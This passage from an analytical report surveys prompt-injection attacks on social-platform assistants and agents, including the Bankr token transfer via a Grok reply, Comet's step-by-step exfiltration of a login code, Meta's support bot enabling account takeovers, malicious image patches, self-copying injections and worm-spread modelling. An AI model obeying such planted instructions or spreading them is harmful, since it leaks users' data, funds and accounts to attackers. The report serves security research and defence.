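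Within a day or two after Rehberger published, xAI had apparently made a change that kept the chat history and username out of the first picture address. But the app still loaded pictures from outside servers, and Rehberger thought data might leak later in a conversation. The separate Grok app for iPhones, which xAI released in January 2025, had the same flaw.

He suggested that an attacker could collect a lot of data by posting an image that went viral. This is possible, but the attack would have affected only viewers who asked Grok about the image in the iPhone app. He reported no case of a criminal trying it.

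### Trigger words in Grok 3

In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer's haiku test showed that a post could affect Grok 3's answers to people who had never seen the post, as long as they used a word he had invented. Stelzer wrote the instruction in decorative Unicode characters, according to Willison, who first mistook them for a language such as Thai. The text was worded as a message from a user who claimed to have agreed with Stelzer that Grok would play along for research.

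The demonstration resembles conditional injection, except that the attacker selects victims by what they ask instead of who they are. An invented word keeps the test clean, but nobody types it by accident, so a real attacker would need a word that people already use, such as the name of a small company. The planted post would then have to compete with genuine posts in Grok's search results, and Stelzer's test doesn't show how often it would succeed.

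### The Bankr transfer

On 4 May 2026, someone used a public reply by Grok to take 3 billion DRB tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet. It looks like theft, although the reports mention no arrest or charge.

Bankr is a service that lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing to its bot, Bankrbot, on X. According to a company statement in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and nobody at xAI administered Grok's. The wallet held DRB (DebtReliefBot) collected from trading fees. Bankrbot could therefore treat a post by @grok as an order from the wallet's owner.

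The wallet first needed permission to make large transfers. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique digital token that works like a membership card, and that this activated the full set of transfer functions. He then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged @bankrbot and plainly requested that the tokens be sent. Bankrbot processed the reply as a command and made the transfer on Base, a blockchain. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes.

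CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the attacker "identified" the membership token in Grok's wallet, but doesn't say who put it there or treat it as the whole explanation for the wallet's permissions. The attacker deleted the Morse-code post before CryptoSlate could examine it, so its exact wording is unknown, and it may also have contained tricks for assembling text from fragments. It is therefore unclear how much Grok was persuaded to do. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker allegedly asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot, while CryptoSlate describes Grok as a helpful decoder.

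The reported value also varies.

| Source | Value of the 3 billion DRB |
|---|---|
| BeInCrypto | About $150,000 in the headline, near $174,000 in the text |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 |
| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 |

AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a value of $155,000 to $180,000 for the transferred tokens. The reported values probably differ because of the token's price, since the whole range corresponds to prices between 0.005 and 0.0067 cents per token. These are market values at about the time of the transfer. None of the reports states how much the attacker got for the tokens, and selling so many quickly may have lowered the price.

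A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds came back and that the DRB community would discuss the remaining 20%. AMBCrypto puts the returned share at 80% to 88%, paid in two other cryptocurrencies, and notes that official statements had not fully confirmed it. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejects that description and says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had found his personal details.

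The attack used Morse code that was visible to anyone reading the thread, rather than instructions hidden in an image, video or metadata field. The translation became dangerous only when Bankrbot read it. Translating Morse code is a reasonable request, so whether Grok itself followed a malicious instruction is debatable.

The Bankr attack is a clearer example of a confused deputy than the video-ad campaign. The fraudsters in that campaign could have posted their link themselves, but the Bankr attacker had no right to spend from Grok's wallet and needed Grok's account to give the order. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent one model from passing an injection to another, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stricter block. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent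 Insurance* (2026) points out that a check on the recipient and the amount would work however an attacker had manipulated the agent.

The same paper describes a larger loss, reported as an error, which shows that giving a model control of a wallet is risky even without a clever attack. A stranger asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate.

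### Meta AI, LinkedIn, Reddit and YouTube

The largest documented crime against a platform's assistant targeted Meta AI and used no hidden content. In March 2026, Meta announced a support assistant that could help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the assistant to change the email address on the account. The assistant changed it, so the attackers could take over the account.

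Meta notified at least 20,225 people that attackers had compromised their accounts, as Whittaker (2026) reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The attackers could see direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta said it didn't know what personal information they had accessed. According to a filing with Maine's attorney general, the attacks lasted from about 17 April to early June. They may have begun earlier, because Telegram messages seen by the news site 404 Media suggested the method had been around for several months.

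Meta told the authorities that the assistant had "functioned as intended" and that a bug in other code meant the system didn't check whether the email address belonged to the account. Many headlines instead said that hackers had tricked the chatbot. Meta's explanation serves its own interests, but it is plausible, because software should make that check before sending a reset link, regardless of the model's output. Meta disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

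On LinkedIn, the known cases are pranks on recruiters. In May 2026, a software developer put an instruction in the "About" section of a profile, and recruiters' bots began sending messages in mock Old English that addressed the developer as "My Lord", according to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*. The Daily Dot describes a similar case in which the profile of a user named Mattis got a recruiter's AI to include a flan recipe in an email. These are indirect prompt injections, but the bots belonged to recruiters or their suppliers, so the pranks provide little evidence about LinkedIn's own AI features.

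The attacks on Reddit also targeted outside systems that read the site. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Cornell Tech researchers, who found that user-written text, sometimes only 13 words long, could change the reports of deep-research agents, which search the web and write answers with citations. According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, blocking sites with user-written content, screening sources and scanning the finished answer all either failed or made the answers worse. A filter for unnatural text backfired because the planted text was more fluent than real comments.

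Companies already do something similar for profit. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking said that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were secretly spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts. Whether this is a crime probably depends on what the posts claim. Like the opinions planted in OpenClaw's memory, such posts can influence a model without giving it instructions. In a demonstration by the browser company Brave, hidden instructions in a Reddit post also took control of an AI browser.

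The 2023 YouTube transcript attack fits the same pattern. The instructions came from YouTube, but the assistant that followed them was ChatGPT.

### How companies handle reports

Rehberger's experience with xAI stems partly from how companies classify reports. Many treat unwanted model output as a safety matter and leaked data as a security matter, but data exfiltration by prompt injection is both. xAI has told researchers to email prompt injection reports to its AI safety team, separately from the HackerOne program that pays for product security bugs. OpenAI's reward program for safety problems explicitly covers third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration, provided that the attacker's text reliably hijacks a user's agent. OpenAI's two review teams can also pass reports to each other.

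xAI's approach isn't unusual. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies generally covered unauthorized access to data but often excluded jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. A report like Rehberger's could fall on either side, depending on whether the company looks at the leaked chat or at the sentence that caused the leak.

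According to *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026), the security company Adversa AI reported in August 2026 that asking Grok to summarize a web page could leak the user's data. xAI had reportedly known about the problem since June and had not acted on it.

Companies seem to act faster when flaws are made public. xAI closed Rehberger's private reports, then changed the iPhone app a day or two after he published his post. In July 2026, a researcher reported that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the uploads appeared to stop soon after the findings were published, and that the company promised to delete everything it had collected. These are only two cases, and the second did not involve prompt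 injection, but they give researchers a reason to publish early. Doing so also tells attackers about flaws that still work.

### Is Grok less secure or just more exposed?

Sorting the cases by whether they needed a public reply helps to separate the two explanations.

| Case | System that failed | Kind | Needed a public reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's audit, 2024 | Grok | Demonstration | No |
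| Trigger words, 2025 | Grok | Demonstration | No |
| Links from video ads, 2025 | Grok | Crime | Yes |
| Bankr transfer, 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | Crime | Yes |
| Adversa AI's report, 2026 | Grok | Demonstration | No |
| Instagram takeovers, 2026 | Meta's support assistant | Crime | No |
| LinkedIn profiles | Recruiters' bots | Prank | No |
| Reddit comments, 2026 | Outside research agents | Demonstration | No |

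Both crimes involving Grok depended on its public replies. The fraudsters needed Grok's account to post their link, and the Bankr attacker needed Grok to post an order where another bot would read it. An assistant that answers only in private can't be used in either way, even if it is easy to fool. Meta AI answered mainly in private for most of this period, so the lack of similar crimes is weak evidence that it is more secure.

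Public replies also make attacks easier to discover. Tal could find hundreds of fraudulent accounts by looking at X. If a Facebook post misled Meta AI in private chats, outsiders would have no public thread to examine, and the users might never notice. The Instagram takeovers were discovered because people lost their accounts, and the exact number is known because Meta had to notify the victims.

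Attackers seem to show up when they know that models will read their posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified more than 3,000 of 228,684 posts (about 1.3%) on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as malicious. That category included ordinary scams and phishing as well as prompt injections, so the share of injections must be smaller.

The three demonstrations on Grok all worked in private, so exposure doesn't explain them. Rehberger, who has tested many assistants, judged that Grok lagged behind its competitors in security and named specific protections it lacked. Willison placed xAI on a "growing list" of AI labs that had released features vulnerable to exfiltration, but thought xAI, unlike the others, didn't seem to take the problem seriously.

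Grok's underlying model may not be much easier to fool than its rivals. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed typed instructions in documents at almost the same rate. Weaknesses in the software around the model and in xAI's response to reports are better documented. For example, a leak that xAI had dismissed in 2024 was still present in a new app the next month.

Exposure probably explains most of the crimes, and slow fixes help explain why researchers kept finding private leaks. Researchers may also prefer to test Grok because it is famous and anyone can post text for it to find. Testing Grok and Meta AI with the same posts and questions would show how much of the difference is real.

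## Can one post take over agents that browse a feed, and spread?

Grok and Meta AI mostly write answers, but an agent can also act. It looks at a web page or a whole screen, chooses an action such as clicking, typing, sharing a post or running a command, carries it out, and then looks again. If an agent obeys an instruction in a post, it can do almost anything the user could do from that screen, including posting the instruction again where other agents may read it.

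Companies already sell agents like this. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views pages, clicks and types as the user would, and calls it a "higher-value target" for attackers. A hijacked agent can do harm directly, using accounts where the user is already logged in, whereas a hijacked answer does harm only if somebody believes it or other software acts on it, as Bankrbot did with Grok's reply.

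### A Reddit comment that took over a browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the competing browser maker Brave, found that a Reddit comment could take control of Comet. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. A user opened the thread and clicked a button to summarize the page.

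After the user's first click, Comet read the covered text and followed its instructions with no further action from the user. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then started a login, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time code, and read the code in the user's open Gmail account. Finally, it posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

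Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another. That protection did not help here because the agent visited each site itself, with the user's logins.

In the last step of Brave's demonstration, Comet followed instructions in a stranger's comment and posted a reply on a social network under the user's name. A self-spreading attack would also need this step. Brave used the reply to carry stolen data and did not try to include a copy of the instructions.

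Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A later fix seemed to work on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) described a second way to attack Comet. Users could take a screenshot of a page and ask Comet about it, and instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background could steer the agent. Brave suspected that Comet used text recognition to extract the words, but couldn't check because the browser's code isn't public. The report's timeline ends with publication, 20 days after Brave told Perplexity about the problem, and lists no fix. Fellou, another AI browser, resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a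 page, even when the user had only asked it to open the page.

Brave published demonstrations without success rates, and it benefits if people distrust its competitors' browsers. But *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists similar demonstrations against larger companies' agents. A web page caused Anthropic's Claude Computer Use to download and run malware, and OpenAI's Operator revealed private information after reading text on GitHub.

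### Malicious image patches

All of these attacks used words, which a text filter might find. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a picture with no readable instruction, which they called a malicious image patch, could take over an agent that controls a whole computer. The patch is an adversarial perturbation, but it must still work after passing through more software than in an ordinary chatbot test.

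Their agent worked in a loop with four stages:

1. Software takes a screenshot.
2. A screen parser finds the buttons, text and pictures. It draws numbered boxes around them and writes a list of what each box contains.
3. The model receives the screenshot with the boxes, resized to fit its input. It also receives the user's request, the developer's instructions, notes on earlier steps and the parser's list. It then writes out its reasoning and the next action as code.
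4. An action interface picks the code out of the model's text and runs it.

The attack is dangerous because, in the last stage, the interface runs any valid code the model writes. An attacker who can make the model write a particular short program can therefore run that program on the user's computer.

Someone who posts a picture on a social network controls only the part of the screen where the picture appears, about a seventh of it in these tests. The problem is otherwise similar to the one for a single image:

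**Minimize L(M(resize(s + δ), w), t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε inside the posted picture and δᵢ = 0 everywhere else.**

Here s is the screenshot with the parser's boxes, w is all the text the model receives, and t is the attacker's program. As before, δ is the set of changes, ε limits each one, and the loss L falls as the model M becomes more likely to write t.

The researchers calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, but they couldn't do this through the parser. They therefore ran the parser first and treated its boxes as fixed. This works only if the changes don't alter the boxes and no box overlaps the picture, since the attacker can't edit what the parser draws. If a box did overlap, they chose a different picture. They also replaced the resizing step with an approximation that allowed the calculation, and rounded every pixel value to a whole number to keep the image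 valid.

They adjusted the picture until the model gave every token of the program a probability of at least 99%. The threshold has to be this high because one wrong token can break a program. If each token had a probability of exactly 99%, their 52-token program, which made the agent open a pornographic website, would come out correctly only 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% of the time. Their other program, 33 tokens long, filled up the computer's memory.

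That calculation applies when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a setting called temperature 1. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. The researchers tested both settings and counted only exact copies of the program as successes.

A patch computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but it always failed on a different screenshot. The researchers then computed patches on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together and tested them on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. The ranges below cover the two programs.

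| Test | Desktop background, temperature 0 | Desktop background, temperature 1 | Bluesky post, temperature 0 | Bluesky post, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same requests and screenshots | 100% | 93% | 100% | 90–92% |
| New requests and screenshots | 100% | 89–90% | 100% | 75–84% |
| Different screen parser | 40–59% | 24–36% | 62–98% | 29–71% |

These are high rates for an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask or what else will be on the screen. In a more realistic test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts on Bluesky, a social network, and the agent had to open a browser and find the site first. On new screenshots at temperature 0, one program ran in 67% of cases and the other in 42%.

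The attack is seriously limited because the attacker needs the model's weights. Aichberger and colleagues made one desktop patch that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, in at least 92% of cases. It failed on a fourth version that they hadn't used to compute it, even though this was the base version of one of the other three. A patch that doesn't transfer between such similar models is unlikely to work on a commercial model with secret weights. Later tests by Chen, Tsai and colleagues support this, since perturbations hardly ever produced an exact tool call on the commercial models of 2026.

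Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so the models are also old. The researchers placed the patches directly on screenshots and assumed that the malicious post came first in the feed. In a real upload, the patch would also have to survive any compression the platform applied.

A patch works most of the time on the models it was made for and almost never on others, so the number of potential victims depends mainly on how many people run agents on those models. The researchers argue that even a one-in-a-million success rate could compromise hundreds of computers if agents had hundreds of millions of users. The arithmetic is right, but their results suggest that success isn't spread evenly across agents.

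### When would a post spread by itself?

Aichberger and colleagues point out that if the attacker's program makes the agent like, comment on or share the post, the picture starts to resemble a computer worm, which is malware that spreads from one machine to another without human help. They didn't test this. Whether such a post would spread depends on its reproduction number, a measure that epidemiologists use for diseases:

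**R = E × h × s**

E is the average number of new agents that see the post each time a hijacked agent shares it, h is the chance that an agent is hijacked when it sees the post, and s is the chance that a hijacked agent manages to share it. R is then the average number of new hijacks that each hijack causes.

Suppose each share reaches 10 agents, the post hijacks 40% of them, and half of the hijacked agents share it. R, the average number of new hijacks each hijacked agent causes, is 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, so the number of new hijacks doubles at each step. Starting from one hijacked agent, the tenth step adds 1,024 more.

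Now suppose only a quarter of the agents run a model on which the attack works. The chance of a hijack falls to 10% and R to 0.5. The spread dies out, because each step produces half as many hijacks as the one before. Each original hijack leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 hijacks, including the original.

Below R = 1, an attacker can still do a lot of harm by getting the first post in front of many agents. If 1,000 agents saw it and it hijacked 100 of them, sharing would bring the number hijacked to about 200. Buying an ad might therefore help an attacker more than making the post copy itself. Above R = 1, a post can still die out early by chance, and its spread slows once many of the agents have seen it.

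Nobody seems to have measured these numbers on a real social network, but E may well be the smallest. If an agent's share got 20 views, as Mei and colleagues found for the typical Grok reply, and one viewer in a hundred was an agent, E would be 0.2, and the post couldn't sustain its own spread even if every hijack succeeded. E could be much higher on a network built for agents, where more of the viewers would be agents.

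### A million simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this kind of spread, simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. There was no social feed, and the software paired the agents at random in each round. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked the other a question about it. The other agent answered and saved the picture in its own album.

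The researchers computed a perturbed picture meant to be chosen from an agent's album whatever the agent planned to discuss, to make that agent ask a harmful question, and to make its partner give a harmful answer. Every time an agent showed the picture to a partner, the partner kept a copy.

If c is the share of agents carrying the picture, it changes over time as follows:

**dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc**

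β is the chance that a carrier passes the picture on when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The division by 2 is there because only half of the agents ask questions in each round. When carriers are rare, their number grows only if β/2 is greater than γ, so the picture dies out if β ≤ 2γ.

This is the same threshold as R = 1. A carrier keeps the picture for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the question in half of them, so it infects about β/(2γ) others early in an outbreak. If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R would be 4, and the picture would spread until 75% of agents carried it, when new infections would balance recoveries.

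In the largest simulation, the picture infected nearly all of the million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. That simulation started with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time, although the paper's title mentions a single image. By the paper's formula, starting from one agent would add about 14 rounds under ideal conditions, so this doesn't change the conclusion much. With 256 agents and one initial carrier, the picture had affected roughly 90% of agents by round 16.

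Agents lost the picture when newer pictures pushed it out of a full album. Cutting the album's capacity from ten pictures to two made agents lose it sooner, which slowed the outbreak but didn't end it. The share of agents showing harmful behavior in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%.

Compression didn't stop the attack either. The researchers designed some pictures to withstand random resizing, mirroring and JPEG compression, allowing larger changes to the pixels, and the share of infected agents still climbed to around 90%. Compression badly weakened Yang and colleagues' perturbations, so designing images to withstand it may help an attacker considerably.

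The simulation made spreading much easier than a social network would. Every agent had to show another agent a picture whenever it asked a question, so the attacker didn't need to get the model to share anything. In the main tests, all the agents ran the same model, and the researchers had its weights. When half the agents ran a second model, the picture still infected almost all of them, but only because the researchers had used both models to compute it. Nobody in the simulation could clear the agents' albums, whereas a social platform can delete a post and all its shares at once.

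Gu and colleagues also tried plain written instructions, both typed and in a picture, and neither infected any agents. This failure may be due more to LLaVA-1.5 than to written instructions, because newer models are much better at following them.

### Copies made by newer models

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had found written prompt injections that its own models would copy. It had been training GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, an AI system that searches for successful attacks. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, but only in simulations.

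The simplest case, described in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), was an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The user asked an agent to reply and book a session, but the email also told the agent to answer in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent did both, so its reply contained the same instructions for the next agent to read. In another case, a fake system warning in a dataset got an agent to delete a report and write the attack into a new file. A third attack led an agent through several Slack messages before the agent forwarded the harmful one.

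Quoting an email in full looks harmless, which probably helps the attack. Sharing and quoting are even more ordinary on a social network, where one tap can copy a post and everything in it.

*OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) describes the affected models as relatively weak. That is fair for the email and file attacks, which worked on GPT-5.4-mini, but the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. These examples show that an agent will make a copy, but calculating R would require knowing how often a copy hijacks the next agent.

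### Has it happened on a real network?

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, seems the most likely place for a worm to appear. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reported researchers' warnings that the site had the "lethal trifecta", meaning its agents hold private data, read untrusted text and can send data out. According to Tenable, a security company, its users are mostly OpenClaw agents, which check in every four hours to read posts. If each infected agent infects two others on average (R = 2), new infections could double ten times in about 40 hours.

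Attackers have targeted these agents. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* reports that researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, found hidden prompt injections in 506 posts, 2.6% of their sample. The article argues that the OpenClaw ecosystem already had every component a prompt worm would need.

Some agents also did what posts told them to. The security company Zenity Labs put links in its own Moltbook posts and mapped the agents that followed them. Following a link is much less serious than running a malicious program, but it shows that a stranger's post could make agents act. A separate Zenity Labs report, *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, describes attacks by others that seemed designed for agents.

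None of this amounts to a worm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that a single actor was behind most of the injection activity researchers observed. A simple count of malicious posts would not distinguish one attacker posting the same text hundreds of times from hundreds of agents copying it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show that an agent had read one copy before it posted the next.

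Moltbook was also a smaller target than it appeared. It had more than 770,000 registered agents, but only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 45 each. A security analysis covered in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* found that the site was smaller and less autonomous than advertised but still open to malicious commands.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published evidence of a prompt injection spreading by itself among real users' agents, on Moltbook or anywhere else. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of one outside its training environments. In August 2026, Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* also treated such a worm as still to come.

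Miessler suggests that an attacker might wait, collecting addresses until enough people have agents reading their messages. In terms of the reproduction number, the attacker would be waiting for E to rise. If Miessler is right, the absence of a worm so far is only weak evidence that agents can resist one.

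## How common are these injections outside the laboratory?

Nobody outside the platforms knows how common prompt injections are in posts on X, Facebook or Instagram. Researchers have counted them on the open web, where they can download pages in bulk, and on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They found many real injections, most of them crude, but these counts don't cover the posts that Grok and Meta AI read.

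### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues published the largest count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, in April 2026. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases, most of them variations on telling a model to forget its earlier instructions. They took phrases from published attacks and swapped in synonyms to produce more. They also included 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected machines.

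The search produced 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, judging similar matches as a group and unclear ones individually. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. However, they automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line that a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display. These matches made up 7,887 of the confirmed injections. The rule is reasonable because such a phrase has no ordinary use in a header, but it means nobody considered the context of about half the confirmed injections.

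About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as headers, metadata and comments in the code. Most of the others were hidden by methods such as matching the text to the background color, or had disappeared by the time the researchers checked. They found only 236 that a visitor could see. Injections in headers are probably less relevant to social-platform assistants, because software that opens a link for a model usually passes on the page's content without the headers.

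Injections are rare in the Common Crawl data, although Khodayari and colleagues call the practice "widespread". They appeared on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. The results from Censys and Shodan can't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers retrieved them by searching for injection phrases. People often copy each other's injections, and just 54 templates account for 95% of them. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times.

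Only 220 of the injections, about 1.4%, came from users' comments on forums, blogs and social media. Site owners wrote 78.4%, and the rest were in material that outsiders had placed on a site, such as job advertisements. These figures don't show how often a comment contains an injection, because the study doesn't estimate how many comments the archive holds.

Another 221 injections were in page metadata, 213 of them in meta tags and eight in page titles. Many were in the OpenGraph tags used for link previews, though the researchers don't give a number. The study doesn't show that any of the 221 reached a social-platform assistant.

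### Attacks or keep-out signs?

The researchers also sorted the injections by purpose. The numbers overlap because one injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include this word |
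| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Do some unrelated task |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the best source |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify protection and bot detection as defensive, and disruption, promotion and theft as offensive. Disruption is hard to classify because a site owner who tells a model to return random numbers may only want to stop AI companies from collecting the site's text. One of the researchers' own examples of data protection is an instruction to return random numbers. If most of the disruptive injections were written for this reason, the injections in the collection are mainly defensive.

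Clearly hostile instructions were much rarer. The researchers found 157 instructions for a model to run a command, such as one that deletes files, and 13 to steal data. Some of these look like jokes, including one to email the model's prompt to a stranger along with a limerick about cheese.

Security companies write defensive instructions too. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, starts with a note telling AI agents not to obey the commands quoted in the report.

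### How often do models obey them?

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly picked 100 different ones and had 13 models summarize the pages they came from. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Obeyed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
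| A snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, while the other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

The researchers think page structure helps because it shows the model that someone hid the instruction. Suppose a page about baking bread contains white text on a white background that tells models to recommend a certain bakery. A model given the HTML also gets the code that makes the text white, while in the plain-text version the instruction looks like part of the article.

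The errors explain some of the difference, because some models could not fit the long HTML pages. But excluding the failed trials raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for full responses, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The 3.9% may also understate how vulnerable models are to plain text, because removing a page's code normally removes its headers and metadata too, so the model may not have received the injection in some of those trials.

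A reply on a social network has no HTML of its own that could reveal an injection, so the plain-text figure is probably the closest to what happens there, though this depends on how the platform labels the parts of the prompt.

All of these rates are far below those from laboratory attacks. In the experiments by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini followed 75% of typed instructions in documents. Here, two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, obeyed in 5 of 800 trials. The tasks were different, and the laboratory researchers wanted their attacks to succeed, while most people who put injections on websites seem to have pasted in a stock phrase that developers have had years to train against. The low rates therefore reflect the quality of today's injections more than models' ability to resist a skilled attacker.

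In six trials, the model pointed out the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### Google's 32% and an ad written for a reviewer

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl in a similar way. Its researchers matched known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

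Google didn't publish the number of injections behind the 32% rise, which could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also doesn't contain the same pages every month, which could account for part of the change. The rise is some evidence of growing interest, but it can't show how common the attacks are.

Most of the injections Google found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. It saw few attempts to steal data, and those were unsophisticated. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools, though people copying a phrase from the same blog post could produce a similar pattern.

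In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a more determined attempt, a web page with instructions aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text said that the ad had already passed a compliance check and instructed the reviewing model to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. Its creator had hidden them in various places and labeled the methods in the code.

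Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but also writes that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use, so the page is evidence only of an attempt. It is still the web finding most relevant to social networks, which depend on advertising and review large numbers of ads automatically. The fraudsters who used Grok in 2025 also had to get their ads past X's review, though there is no sign that they used an injection to do it.

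### Counts from Moltbook

Researchers can collect most of what appears on the social network Moltbook, so they can calculate an injection rate for the whole network. Three teams did so for its first weeks: Simula, in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026); Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*; and the security company 10a Labs, in *When Agents Talk*.

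| Team | Material, from 28 January 2026 | What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simula | 22,614 posts and comments over 3 days | Prompt injections aimed at AI readers | 506 (2.2%) |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments over 9 days | Text matching patterns for prompt injection | About 590 (0.1%) |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts over 17 days | Malicious posts of any kind, including scams | 3,378 (1.5%) |

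The first two rates differ by a factor of about 18, even though both teams seem to have used the same archive. Timing explains part of the difference because attacks made up a larger share of posts in the first days, but definitions probably matter more. Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted "hidden instructions" and "API injection" separately from prompt injection. In another scan of the same data, they found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including text telling them to ignore previous instructions. Their paper therefore supports a count of either about 590 or more than eight times that number.

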